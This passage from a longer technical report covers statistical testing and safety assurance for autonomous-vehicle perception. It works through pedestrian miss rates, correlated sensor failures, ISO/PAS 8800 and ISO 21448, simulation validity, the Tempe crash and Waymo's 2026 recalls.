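At one encounter per 100 miles, 300,000 encounters take 30 million miles of driving. Proving that the model meets the same crash limit would take 300 million miles if developers counted serious crashes instead. This tenfold reduction depends on the estimate that one miss in ten ends in a serious crash. If the true figure is three in ten, a model that only just meets the limit on misses will cause three times the permitted number of serious crashes. Developers can collect encounters faster on crowded streets or by staging them on a test track, as long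 as those encounters resemble the ones the fleet will have.

The number of trials needed also depends on the statistical rule. Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probability as the number of failures plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. By that rule, about 2 million trials without a failure are enough for their blocked-lane example. This gives an average estimate, though, and a 95% upper limit at the same level would require about 6 million trials without a failure.

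Camera frames cannot be counted as separate encounters. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second during a three-second encounter produces 90 pictures of the same person. A set of 300,000 such pictures therefore comes from only about 3,300 encounters, and even a perfect result supports a miss rate no lower than about 1 in 1,100.

The pictures are not independent tests because whatever hides a person in one, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, is usually still there in the next. Suppose two detectors each have seven pictures in which to find a pedestrian, and each misses the pedestrian in 10% of pictures overall. If the first detector's misses are random, it will miss a pedestrian in all seven pictures only once in 10 million encounters. If the second misses one pedestrian in ten in every picture and always detects the others, it will miss the pedestrian completely in one encounter in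 ten.

Gottschalk and colleagues count only one picture for every one to ten metres driven, assuming that little correlation remains after ten metres. That assumption may be reasonable for the road and the background, but their method still counts the same pedestrian 4 to 40 times on a 40-metre approach.

Separate encounters can share causes too, for instance if many happen at the same crossing. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and *r* is the correlation between them. If the 300,000 encounters come from 3,000 crossings, with 100 at each and a correlation of 0.05, they are equivalent to about 50,000 independent ones. A test with no misses would then support a miss rate of about 1 in 17,000.

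The developer also has to find the detector's misses. A person the detector missed isn't on the car's own list of detected objects, so somebody has to label the recordings independently. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that this takes 5 to 90 minutes a picture, which costs from under €1 to €22.50. Labelling one picture from each of 300,000 encounters would cost between about €230,000 and €6.8 million. A carmaker can afford that, but checking a track takes several pictures per encounter and so would cost more.

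*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes how developers reduce this work with labelling models that run on computers outside the car. If such a model learned from the same data as the one in the car, it may miss the same people, and comparing the two models' outputs would not reveal the error.

### Redundant channels and shared causes

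Two detection channels, such as a camera and lidar, can reduce both missed pedestrians and the testing required. If either channel can trigger braking, the system misses a pedestrian only when both channels do. If each channel misses 3 in 1,000 pedestrians and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian in 9 of every million encounters (0.003 × 0.003), just within the permitted 10 in a million. A few thousand encounters are enough to check each channel's own rate.

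Werling and colleagues work through a similar case with three sensors, in which the car brakes if at least two detect the pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. If the sensors fail independently, the system's estimated failure rate is 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Requiring two sensors to agree also keeps a single false detection from stopping the car, whereas a car that brakes when either of two channels detects a pedestrian reacts to the false alarms of both.

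If a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause that defeats both channels, these shared misses occur in 300 encounters per million. The other misses still coincide by chance in about 7 per million. The total is 307 per million, about thirty times the limit. Reliability engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model, where beta is the shared fraction of misses.

| Share of each channel's misses with a common cause | Encounters per million in which both miss | Multiple of the permitted rate |
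|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 39 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 307 | 31 |
| 60% | 1,801 | 180 |

To stay within the limit, the two channels could share no more than about one miss in 3,000.

Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share weaknesses. Werling and colleagues note that radar and lidar software both sometimes have difficulty separating stationary objects from the background. A second sensor also gives little protection against an error in a stage that both sensors share, such as the classification and tracking that failed in Tempe. In Werling and colleagues' example, the channels stay separate through more of the processing. Each has its own neural network, trained on separately collected data, and independently checks whether the car is too close to an obstacle.

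Gottschalk and colleagues tested how far separate training makes two networks' errors independent. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple colour pictures, and varied whether the two networks had the same training data, structure and method of setting the starting weights. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. When misses are rare, this correlation roughly equals the shared fraction in the table. Using separate training data lowered the correlation most, from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, while changing the structure or starting weights made almost no difference. The images were small and the networks error-prone, so the figures do not transfer to a car's camera and lidar. But the results do show that a developer cannot assume two networks err independently just because separate teams trained them on different recordings.

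Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate that proving that the correlation between the channels' failures is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. In the pedestrian example, ruling out shared misses at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would again take about 300,000 encounters, this time with both channels running. Redundancy can still make the car much safer, but it shortens the test only if the developer has other evidence that the channels fail independently, such as experiments on conditions that might affect both sensors.

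### Writing requirements as test data

A specification must also give the conditions in which a miss rate applies. To illustrate their proposed specification for test data, Kuwajima and colleagues assign a share of the data to each combination of weather and time of day.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rain | 20% | 10% |

A test set of 10,000 pictures would therefore include 4,000 from fine days and 1,000 from rainy nights. Each condition also has a required confusion matrix, a table that sets how often the model may give each answer for each kind of object. Kuwajima and colleagues fill in two as examples.

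| Condition | Actual object | Classified as pedestrian | Classified as vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | Pedestrian | 90% | 10% |
| Fine day | Vehicle | 20% | 80% |
| Rainy night | Pedestrian | 85% | 15% |
| Rainy night | Vehicle | 15% | 85% |

A reviewer can object to these tables before anyone trains a model. They might ask why there is no row for snow or dusk, or challenge the numbers. Kuwajima and colleagues explain that the requirement gives priority to recognising pedestrians on fine days because many are out then, whereas rainy nights bring many vehicles. This helps overall accuracy, but it lets the model misclassify more pedestrians in the conditions where they are hardest to see.

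The matrices also have no column for objects the model fails to detect. They suit a classifier that is given objects already found, but a detector has to find them itself. A fuller requirement might allow the model to classify 8 of 100 pedestrians as vehicles and miss 2. It would also limit how often the model reports a pedestrian on an empty road.

Dividing the test by condition weakens the evidence for each one. If 300,000 encounters follow the shares in the table, only 30,000 are on rainy nights, and finding no misses among them supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Showing 1 in 100,000 separately for all four conditions would take 1.2 million encounters. Real specifications need far more than two attributes, and ten attributes with three values each make 59,049 combinations.

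The *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022), from the Japanese government research institute AIST, works through a fictional driving system in a similar way. It checks separately whether developers have analysed the problem sufficiently, whether their cases cover the problem, and whether the datasets cover those cases.

Werling and colleagues use simulated data to illustrate how experiments can show which attributes matter. In their example, an engineering team considers four factors that might affect the distance at which a sensor detects a stopped vehicle: the vehicle's sideways position, its angle, the automated car's speed and rain. Changing one factor at a time from a fixed starting point, over 100 trials, suggests that only position and speed matter. Testing all 16 combinations six times each, for 96 trials, shows that the angle matters too. The one-at-a-time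 trials missed this because they changed the angle only at low speed, and in the formula used to generate the data, the angle has an effect only at high speed. A table that listed results by angle and by speed, but not by both together, could hide the same weakness.

### Reading the scores

A single score for the whole test set can hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose a model misses 0.5 pedestrians per 100,000 encounters in three of the four conditions, but 5.5 per 100,000 on rainy nights. With the shares in the table, its average is exactly 1 per 100,000, so it meets the overall limit even though the 10% of encounters on rainy nights account for 55% of the misses. If the developer cannot improve the model quickly, it can exclude rainy nights from the operational design domain, but this works only if the car can reliably tell when it has started to rain.

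Label errors limit how small a miss rate the test can measure. If one encounter in 1,000 has a faulty label, 300,000 encounters would include 300 faulty labels, but a model at the permitted limit would miss only about three pedestrians. A label for a person who wasn't there creates an apparent miss, so reviewers have to check every apparent miss. If a real person has no label, the test won't count a failure to detect them. Reviewing only apparent misses would not find that failure, and the corrected miss rate would be too low.

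Abbaspour and colleagues describe a repeating process, the data flywheel, in which developers flag wrong predictions and suspect labels, relabel the pictures, retrain the model and install it again. Comparing predictions with labels does not reveal a person whom both omit. People can find some of these cases by labelling a random sample again from scratch. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring how often labellers disagree, and note that some disagreement arises because the concept itself is unclear. Without a rule for a person pushing a bicycle, for example, even careful labellers may disagree on whether to label that person a pedestrian or a cyclist.

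The usual score for a detector is average precision. The model gives each detection a confidence, and the tester counts the detection as correct if its box overlaps a labelled box by enough. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more real objects, which raises recall, but usually lets in more false detections, which lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall in one number, which testers often average over the object classes. But the car runs with particular threshold settings, and average precision doesn't measure how well the detector performs at those settings. The standard score also gives a distant pedestrian on the pavement the same weight as one about to step in front of the car.

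In an illustrative test set of 1,000 pedestrians, 100 are close enough to the car's path to need a reaction and 900 are not. Model A misses 50 of the 900 and none of the 100. Model B misses 20 of the 900 and 10 of the 100. B finds 97% of all pedestrians and A finds 95%, so average precision will probably favour B if their false detections are similar. But if a miss among the 900 counts a hundredth as much as a miss among the 100, A scores 0.5 weighted misses and B scores 10.2, about twenty times as many.

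Abrecht and colleagues find the same problem in training. Standard training penalises errors equally on every example, although some errors could do far more harm than others. Developers can give dangerous cases a larger penalty or include more of them in the training data. If they also add more dangerous cases to the test data, they must correct for this before reporting a miss rate for ordinary driving.

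The weights need justification too. Distance alone is a poor measure of danger, because a person 10 metres away behind a barrier may be safer than one 40 metres ahead who is walking towards the car's path. A better weight would account for the paths of the person and the car, the stopping distance and the likely collision speed. But each added factor brings another assumption about behaviour or injury, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own model. It is safer to fix the weights before the test and publish the unweighted results as well.

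### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 gives carmakers a process for this work. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. According to BSI, the British standards body, it deals mainly with machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO explains in the introduction that AI is used in too many ways and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on the process or the product. The document instead calls for an assurance argument specific to each project, so it is unlikely to set a permitted miss rate for pedestrians.

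It also leaves hazard and risk analysis to other standards, mainly ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 then covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still applies to the complete vehicle function and its conventional parts. In the three-sensor arrangement, ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the networks that detect the pedestrian. The short program that counts their votes is ordinary software, and Werling and colleagues test every line and branch of it under ISO 26262.

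The developer next derives safety requirements for the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists the recommended starting points, including the safety requirements already assigned to the AI system, a definition of its input space, safety analyses, and weaknesses discovered in operation. In the running example, the limit of 1 miss in 100,000 would be an assigned requirement, and the table of weather and time of day would be part of the input definition.

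ISO/PAS 8800 gives datasets their own life cycle, from safety analysis and requirements through design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. For example, verification might confirm that the test set contains the 1,000 rainy-night pictures its specification requires, while validation would check whether those pictures resemble rainy nights in the area where the cars will drive. Other chapters cover testing the model alone and within the larger system, analysing its failures, and collecting data from vehicles in use.

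Werling and colleagues built their framework partly on ISO/PAS 8800. They note that, unlike ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 does not recommend stricter development methods for more dangerous functions. ISO listed ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, so it may soon change.

### Driving models without a separate perception output

All these tests compare the software's list of detected objects with labels, but an end-to-end driving model may not produce such a list. It is a single network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a path for the car to follow. Abbaspour and colleagues describe several designs. Some, including the research systems UniAD and VAD, keep recognisable stages for perception and planning. Others plan without a complete perception output. Newer designs build on models trained on both pictures and text, and can produce a written explanation along with the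 path.

In a conventional system, the planner receives a summary of the scene, and anything perception leaves out or gets wrong affects every later stage. Training all the stages together can reduce this loss of information. A model with no fixed classes could also avoid the switching between classes that delayed the car's response in Tempe. It could brake for an obstacle without classifying it, although nothing guarantees that it would.

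Without a list of objects, developers check how the car drives. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Waymo uses a separate model called the Critic to search records of more than 100 million autonomous miles for poor driving. Waymo then runs those cases in a closed-loop simulator, where the car's actions change what happens next, and uses them for further training. The Critic also needs testing, because if it misses a pedestrian, it may not flag a car that passes too close to them. Abbaspour and colleagues also report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, a large source of unusual cases.

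The error budget still works for an end-to-end model if the developer counts unsafe reactions instead of missed detections. Werling and colleagues set their first allowances this way, for hazardous behaviour of the whole car, whatever its cause. In the pedestrian example, the model might have to react safely in all but 1 in 100,000 critical encounters, and the test would again need about 300,000 encounters without an unsafe reaction. The result would cover planning as well as perception and reflect safety on the road more directly.

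Running the test is harder for an end-to-end model, however. The developer can test a perception model on stored recordings because its outputs do not affect what the sensors recorded. An end-to-end model may brake earlier or steer differently from the car that made the recording, and the recorded images then no longer match what its sensors would record. The developer can compare the model's first planned path with what the original driver did, but has to simulate each encounter or drive it on a track to find out how it would have ended.

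Failures are also harder to explain. If the car brakes late, its path alone doesn't show whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian, misjudged their direction or detected them correctly but planned badly. Investigators of the Tempe crash could follow how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed from second to second because the software recorded it. Developers need similar detail to know whether to collect more pictures of pedestrians or change how the model learns to plan.

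Some driving models add perception outputs for inspection. These outputs are most useful when the planner uses them. Systems such as PARA-Drive compute detections and the path in parallel, so they can detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path without taking the pedestrian into account. Written explanations have a similar weakness. Abbaspour and colleagues describe how the training data for NVIDIA's Alpamayo models links each driving decision to evidence in the scene, but a model can still learn to write a plausible reason that played no part in choosing the path.

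Developers could also keep a separate perception system as a check. In the BMW system that Werling and colleagues describe, a main channel using all the sensors normally drives the car. Simpler channels, each using one sensor, check whether the car is keeping a safe distance, and if at least two detect that it isn't, the car switches to a fallback path. An end-to-end model could replace the main channel, with the perception error budget applied to the checking channels. Developers could test those channels against labelled encounters as usual, but someone would still have to specify what the channels must detect.

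## Finding scenes the designers did not foresee

A test set can measure a miss rate only for conditions that somebody thought to include. Nobody at Uber had provided for a person crossing away from a crosswalk, so a test based on the same assumptions would have passed the software that failed in Tempe. ISO 21448, the 2022 international standard for hazards that arise without a fault, deals largely with such omissions. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which means whether a vehicle is acceptably safe when every part works as designed, given that the design may not suit every situation.

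In the standard, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the design. It may be in the specification, as in Tempe, or in performance, as when a detector trained on pedestrians still misses some of them. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as a person stepping off the kerb between two crossings.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer has identified them and whether the vehicle behaves safely in them. The examples here are illustrative.

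| | Vehicle behaves safely | Vehicle behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Developer knows the scenario | A pedestrian on a crossing by day | A pedestrian in thick fog, detected too late to stop |
| Developer does not know it | A person on stilts, whom the detector happens to find | A person carrying a large mirror, whom the detector misses |

Developers first describe the function and its operational design domain (ODD). They list the harm the function could do and look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could lead to it. For each dangerous scenario they find, they improve the sensors or software, restrict the function so that the vehicle avoids the scenario, or show that the risk is already small enough. They then have to confirm by testing that the remedy works.

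Developers cannot write tests for dangerous scenarios they haven't thought of, so they expose the vehicle to situations they did not choose, by driving long distances under supervision or running randomised simulations, and examine every dangerous event. Suppose 100,000 miles produce 12 such events, of which 9 match scenarios on the developer's list and 3 do not. Unlisted scenarios were then causing dangerous behaviour about 30 times per million miles. Engineers add the 3 to the list and work on them. If the developer's limit is one per million miles, the formula for miles without a crash applies again, and the developer needs about 3 million more miles without a dangerous event from an unlisted scenario.

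How often vehicles meet the scenarios in each group, and how badly those scenarios can end, matter more than the number of scenarios. A developer could add a thousand harmless variations of a pedestrian crossing to its list of scenarios without making the fleet safer.

### Outside the limits, rare or misread

News reports and companies often use "edge case" for anything surprising that an automated vehicle gets wrong. The label covers three situations that need different remedies.

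A scene can lie outside the ODD, for example when a vehicle designed only for clear roads encounters snow. Perception may well fail there, but the developer never claimed it would work. If the vehicle drives on, the fault lies in how the operating limits were enforced, because either the operator failed to keep the vehicle away or the vehicle failed to detect that conditions had changed.

A scene can also be rare but inside the ODD, such as a loose horse on a city street in clear weather. The road, speed and weather are all within the stated limits, so the vehicle has to handle the scene even if its training data contained no horses. The developer can collect pictures of horses, or design the planner to avoid any solid object whatever its class.

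A model can also fail in a familiar scene, as when a detector misses an ordinary pedestrian in a dark coat. Looking for new kinds of scene does not help with this failure. Addressing it requires both more training data for known conditions and encounter tests that establish a miss rate.

How the developer words the ODD can move a failure from one group to another. For example, if the developer excludes work zones, they are all formally outside the ODD, but a vehicle still has to recognise a work zone to stay out of it, unless the operator can keep vehicles away by some other means, such as a map.

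### Estimating how many surprises remain

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method during their wartime codebreaking that can estimate how likely a fleet is to meet something new. Good published it in 1953. It needs only a log of events sorted into kinds:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose reviewers have logged 100 unusual obstructions.

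| Kind of obstruction | Events |
|---|---|
| Box or mattress in the lane | 41 |
| Fallen branch | 27 |
| Loose dog | 14 |
| Flooded lane | 9 |
| Two kinds seen twice each | 4 |
| Five kinds seen once each | 5 |

The next obstruction has an estimated 5/100, or 5%, chance of being a new kind. If the fleet meets one obstruction every 10,000 miles, it will meet a new kind about every 200,000 miles.

To see why this works, suppose we pick one of the 100 logged events at random. Its kind is absent from the other 99 only if it appears once in the whole log. This is true of five of the 100 events, so the chance is 5%. The next event on the road has almost the same chance of being new, provided that traffic produces the same mixture of events as before.

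How quickly the chance falls depends on how many rare kinds there are. Suppose unseen kinds make up 1% of all events, and the fleet then meets 5,000 more events, which takes 50 million miles at the same rate. If the 1% consists of 10 kinds, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per event, the fleet will very likely meet them all, and the expected share of unseen kinds falls below 0.01%. If the 1% consists of 10,000 kinds, each with a chance of 1 in a million per event, the fleet will meet only about 50 of them. Even if the developer fixed all 50, unseen kinds would still make up 0.995% of events.

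People in the industry call the many kinds of rare, unforeseen scene the long tail. Philip Koopman argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the long tail limits how safe a developer can make a vehicle by fixing surprises one at a time. General defences, such as slowing down for anything the software cannot identify, are more useful here because they may work for kinds of scene that nobody has recorded.

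The estimate has limits of its own. If five vehicles pass the same misplaced sign in one night, the log counts that kind of event five times, although the fleet has met only one new situation. This wrongly lowers the estimated chance of a surprise. The log also omits events that neither the software nor a person noticed, and the calculation gives harmless and deadly surprises the same weight.

### Searching logs and listing hazards

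Waiting for traffic to produce rare scenes is slow, so developers also search for them. A fleet records far more driving than people can watch, so programs select clips for review, for example those with hard braking, a takeover by the supervisor, or conflicting camera and lidar detections. Programs can also use later frames to find objects the software missed earlier. If the software first tracks a pedestrian at 12 metres on a straight, open street, the person was almost certainly in view earlier, and engineers can go back through the recording to find out why the detector missed them.

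Each of these searches depends on a sign that something went wrong. If no sensor channel detects a person and that person happens to stay clear of the car, there is no such sign, so reviewers also need to check some recordings at random.

Experts can look for hazards without waiting for them to appear in a recording. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) adapts a method from the chemical industry, where engineers ask, for each part of a plant, what would happen with no flow, more flow or reversed flow. The computer-vision version applies similar guide words to the light sources, the air, the objects and the camera. For example, "less" transparent air gives fog, and a "more" reflective object gives a polished tanker that mirrors the road. Developers can compare the resulting catalogue of hundreds of hazards with a test set to find which hazards are missing from the set.

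The method is good at finding physical causes of a poor image. It is less suited to finding errors in interpreting a scene, such as treating a lane closed by a line of cones as open. The list also does not show how often each hazard occurs, so the developer still needs road data to decide which ones matter most.

### Varying scenarios and perception errors

A third approach starts with a scenario that the developer already knows and varies its speeds, distances, weather and other parameters. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. However, the ten attributes in the earlier example have only 405 pairs of values among their 59,049 combinations, and fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can cover every pair. Such tests would probably have exposed the weakness in Werling and colleagues' simulated sensor data that appeared only when an angled vehicle was combined with a high speed. They could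 still miss a failure that requires three conditions at once.

Developers can also use an optimiser, which runs a test, measures how close it came to a collision and changes the parameters to make the next one closer. This efficiently finds the limits of safe behaviour. But the optimiser can only vary the parameters it is given, so it can't produce a flood unless water is one of them.

Engineers use perception error models to test how the planner handles faulty information. They compare the software's past detections with labels and measure how often it loses objects, misplaces them or changes their class. They then simulate traffic and corrupt the correct list of objects in the same ways before passing it to the planner. This takes much less computation than creating realistic images.

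The error model has to reproduce how errors cluster in time. If a detector misses 10% of its readings at random, as in the earlier example, it misses seven in a row only once in 10 million series of seven readings. Now suppose that at each reading the detector has a 2% chance of losing a tracked object and an 18% chance of finding a lost one again. It still misses 10% of readings overall, because 2/(2 + 18) is 0.1, but the chance of seven misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.82⁶, or about 3%. A planner that looks safe with the first error model could be dangerous with the second.

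Engineers could use this method to add the class changes and lost tracks from the Tempe crash to thousands of other scenes and see when the car still brakes in time. But the errors come from labelled recordings, so a model fitted to them cannot predict how the detector will respond to a kind of object that is new to it.

### Generating images and traffic

Synthetic sensor data lets developers test perception itself. A simulator such as the open-source CARLA renders camera images and lidar points for scenes that engineers design, so they can put a sofa on a motorway at dusk without endangering anyone. Newer generative models produce video of a drive from text, earlier images or a planned path. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) observe in *TeraSim* that such video can look real while road users behave wrongly or vehicles break the laws of physics, and that these errors get worse in longer simulations.

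Their own system, developed mainly at the University of Michigan, generates traffic. The researchers add dangerous actions to a model of ordinary behaviour learned from recordings. Each action has a condition that allows it, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver might fail to brake when the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres and at least 5 metres a second slower. The software makes such actions more frequent at critical moments and is meant to correct for this when it estimates a crash rate, as in the importance sampling described earlier.

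The researchers tested Autoware, an open-source driving system used in research and development. In one simulated crash, another vehicle cut in sharply and Autoware braked to a complete stop. The other vehicle left, Autoware pulled away slowly, and a car behind ran into it. The researchers had thought of each element, but they had not written the sequence as a test. Generative simulation is useful for finding combinations like this, but it cannot produce an object or behaviour that none of its components can represent.

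Sun and colleagues also ran about 6,000 episodes and estimated that Autoware's planner crashes 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 240 miles. That is about 2,000 times the human rate they use for comparison. They gave the planner the true state of the traffic lights and surrounding objects, so no crash in this test came from a perception error. Autoware would normally rely on its own detections, and the test did not measure how many crashes errors in those detections would add.

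The comparison with human drivers is rough. The human figure of 1.86 crashes per million miles is close to the national rate for police-reported crashes, which omits many minor crashes because people do not report them, while a simulator can register every contact. The paper also gives no margin of error. These problems are unlikely to explain a 2,000-fold difference, but the result applies to one research planner in one simulated environment and does not show how safe a commercial fleet would be.

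### Whether simulated failures match real ones

There is encouraging evidence that synthetic images predict real perception failures in some familiar conditions, but little evidence that they do so in unforeseen ones. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016), Gaidon, Wang and colleagues recreated recorded street scenes in a graphics engine and found that tracking software behaved similarly on both versions. Its performance sometimes fell sharply when they changed the weather and lighting in the virtual scenes. These results support using simulation to compare conditions, but similar average scores do not establish that the software fails on the same objects in real and virtual scenes.

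A later study, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2021), reports less reassuring results from running the same scenarios for a pedestrian-detection system in two commercial simulators. Both exposed weaknesses, but they differed noticeably in which tests ended in a safety violation and in how the cars and pedestrians moved. At least one simulator must therefore have simulated some scenarios inaccurately.

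Engineers could check the simulator directly by staging encounters on a test track, recreating each one in simulation and comparing the misses case by case. Suppose the detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in both settings, so the miss rates match. If 18 of the missed pedestrians are the same, the simulator is reproducing most of the causes. If only one is the same, the overlap is little better than the 0.4 expected by chance, and engineers could spend months fixing failures that occur only in the simulator.

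Even a good result would apply only to the conditions on the track. If nobody has recorded a scene, engineers have no real data to compare the synthetic version with. It makes sense for them to treat a simulated failure as a possible problem to check with real sensors, and to give much less weight to a simulated success with an unfamiliar object.

### The Tempe crash as a failure of foresight

In 2018, Uber's software failed to recognise a person crossing the street away from a crosswalk, which people do every day. Anyone counting new kinds of event would therefore soon have classed this one as familiar. Searching ordinary street recordings for people crossing between junctions could have exposed the gap in the specification with little effort.

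The perception system took most of the available time to recognise the danger, and the braking logic then added a further delay. According to the NTSB's final report, Uber had programmed the system to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because false alarms were making the car brake unnecessarily. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited one second. Braking immediately would still have lowered the collision speed.

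The operator was the safeguard against both faults, but she was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate supervision of its operators and inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.

A narrower ODD would have prevented the crash only by excluding roads where people might cross between crosswalks, which would rule out most city streets. Uber removed the danger by stopping all its public-road testing after the crash, but its engineers still had to correct the software before testing resumed.

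### Flooded roads

Waymo's 2026 recalls show what happens when a fleet encounters a dangerous scenario after release. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update.

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

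The perception system had detected the hazard, so this was mainly a failure of the driving decision. The system had classed the water only as potentially impassable, which suggests that its estimate of the depth was uncertain. A cautious planner would have stopped the car because of that uncertainty.

Waymo narrowed its operating limits the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Such limits depend on predicting where water will collect. In May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. These may not have been the fast roads that the April limits covered, so the limits may have worked as designed, but they did not keep the fleet out of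 flood water. Pausing service in a whole area does, but it leaves riders there without the service.

When NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May, Waymo had yet to supply a final remedy.

### Freeway work zones

The next recall concerned road works on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. The cars did not recognise the signs, which makes this a perception failure. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

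On 18 May seven more cars entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, this time by driving between the cones that closed them. Waymo says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The first is a planning failure and the second a perception failure, and Waymo does not specify which occurred in which car. Judging the remedy requires knowing the cause, because training on more pictures of cones will not help a car that recognises a closed lane and enters it to avoid something else.

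Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might already be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made its remote staff better able to assist. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every vehicle that could operate without a driver had the update.

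Taking the cars off freeways stopped the entries for as long as it lasted. The remedy that allowed them back was less successful.

### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing all traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

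Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the recall, says the eight cars failed to correctly recognise lanes closed by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, which would make perception the main cause. It also reports that Waymo narrowed its operating limits on 6 November to make its cars less likely to enter such lanes. On 9 November three more cars drove into a work zone marked with cones. Waymo tightened the limits again over the next two days, and by 11 November it had applied an interim remedy to all 4,488 vehicles in the recall, numbered 26E086.

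The first set of limits failed within three days. The reports do not explain how those limits worked, but any limit aimed only at closed lanes depends on knowing where the closed lanes are. If a company's list includes 90% of closures and its cars avoid all of those, they still encounter the other 10% with the same perception software as before. A ban on all freeway driving is much easier to enforce, because a map shows which roads are freeways.

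Three days was also far too short to establish that the change worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is one every 4.6 days. If incidents were independent, the fleet would need about 14 days without one, at the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Showing that it had fallen to a tenth would take about 139 such days. Incidents that involve several cars at one closure are not independent, so the fleet would actually need longer.

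The repeated failures also show why it matters how a developer sorts scenes. "Freeway work zone" was a known dangerous scenario by June, but a sign at a ramp, a row of cones and a line of patrol cars can each cause the software to fail in a different way, and a fix tested on some of them may not work on the others. A developer that logged them all under one heading would underestimate how often unforeseen scenes still occur.

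The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless vehicles in the state, barred Waymo's vehicles from freeways on 11 November. A DMV spokesperson said they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, The Straits Times). According to CBS News, the DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective actions following incidents in May. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. It said none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or an injury.

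Waymo still had no final remedy on 30 November, when Rivers reported on the recall. California's ban on driverless service and testing on freeways has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo has to show that its corrections work, including that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It can gather some of that evidence with specialists behind the wheel, as it told CBS News it would. Its cars still operate on ordinary streets in California.

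### Officers directing traffic

Waymo filed another recall, 26E087, on the same day as the one for closed lanes. It followed a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report on a Waymo crash in Austin that month, probably describes the same collision. It lists a speed of 8 mph and no reported injuries.

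The car recognised the officer's signal but stopped following it once the officer was out of view. This fault involves both perception and planning. A tracker should keep a record that a hidden officer is probably still there, and a planner should treat an order to stop as valid until somebody cancels it. A test of hand-signal recognition alone would have counted this encounter as a success. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes similar behaviour in an earlier recall, in which cars stopped for school buses and then moved off too soon.

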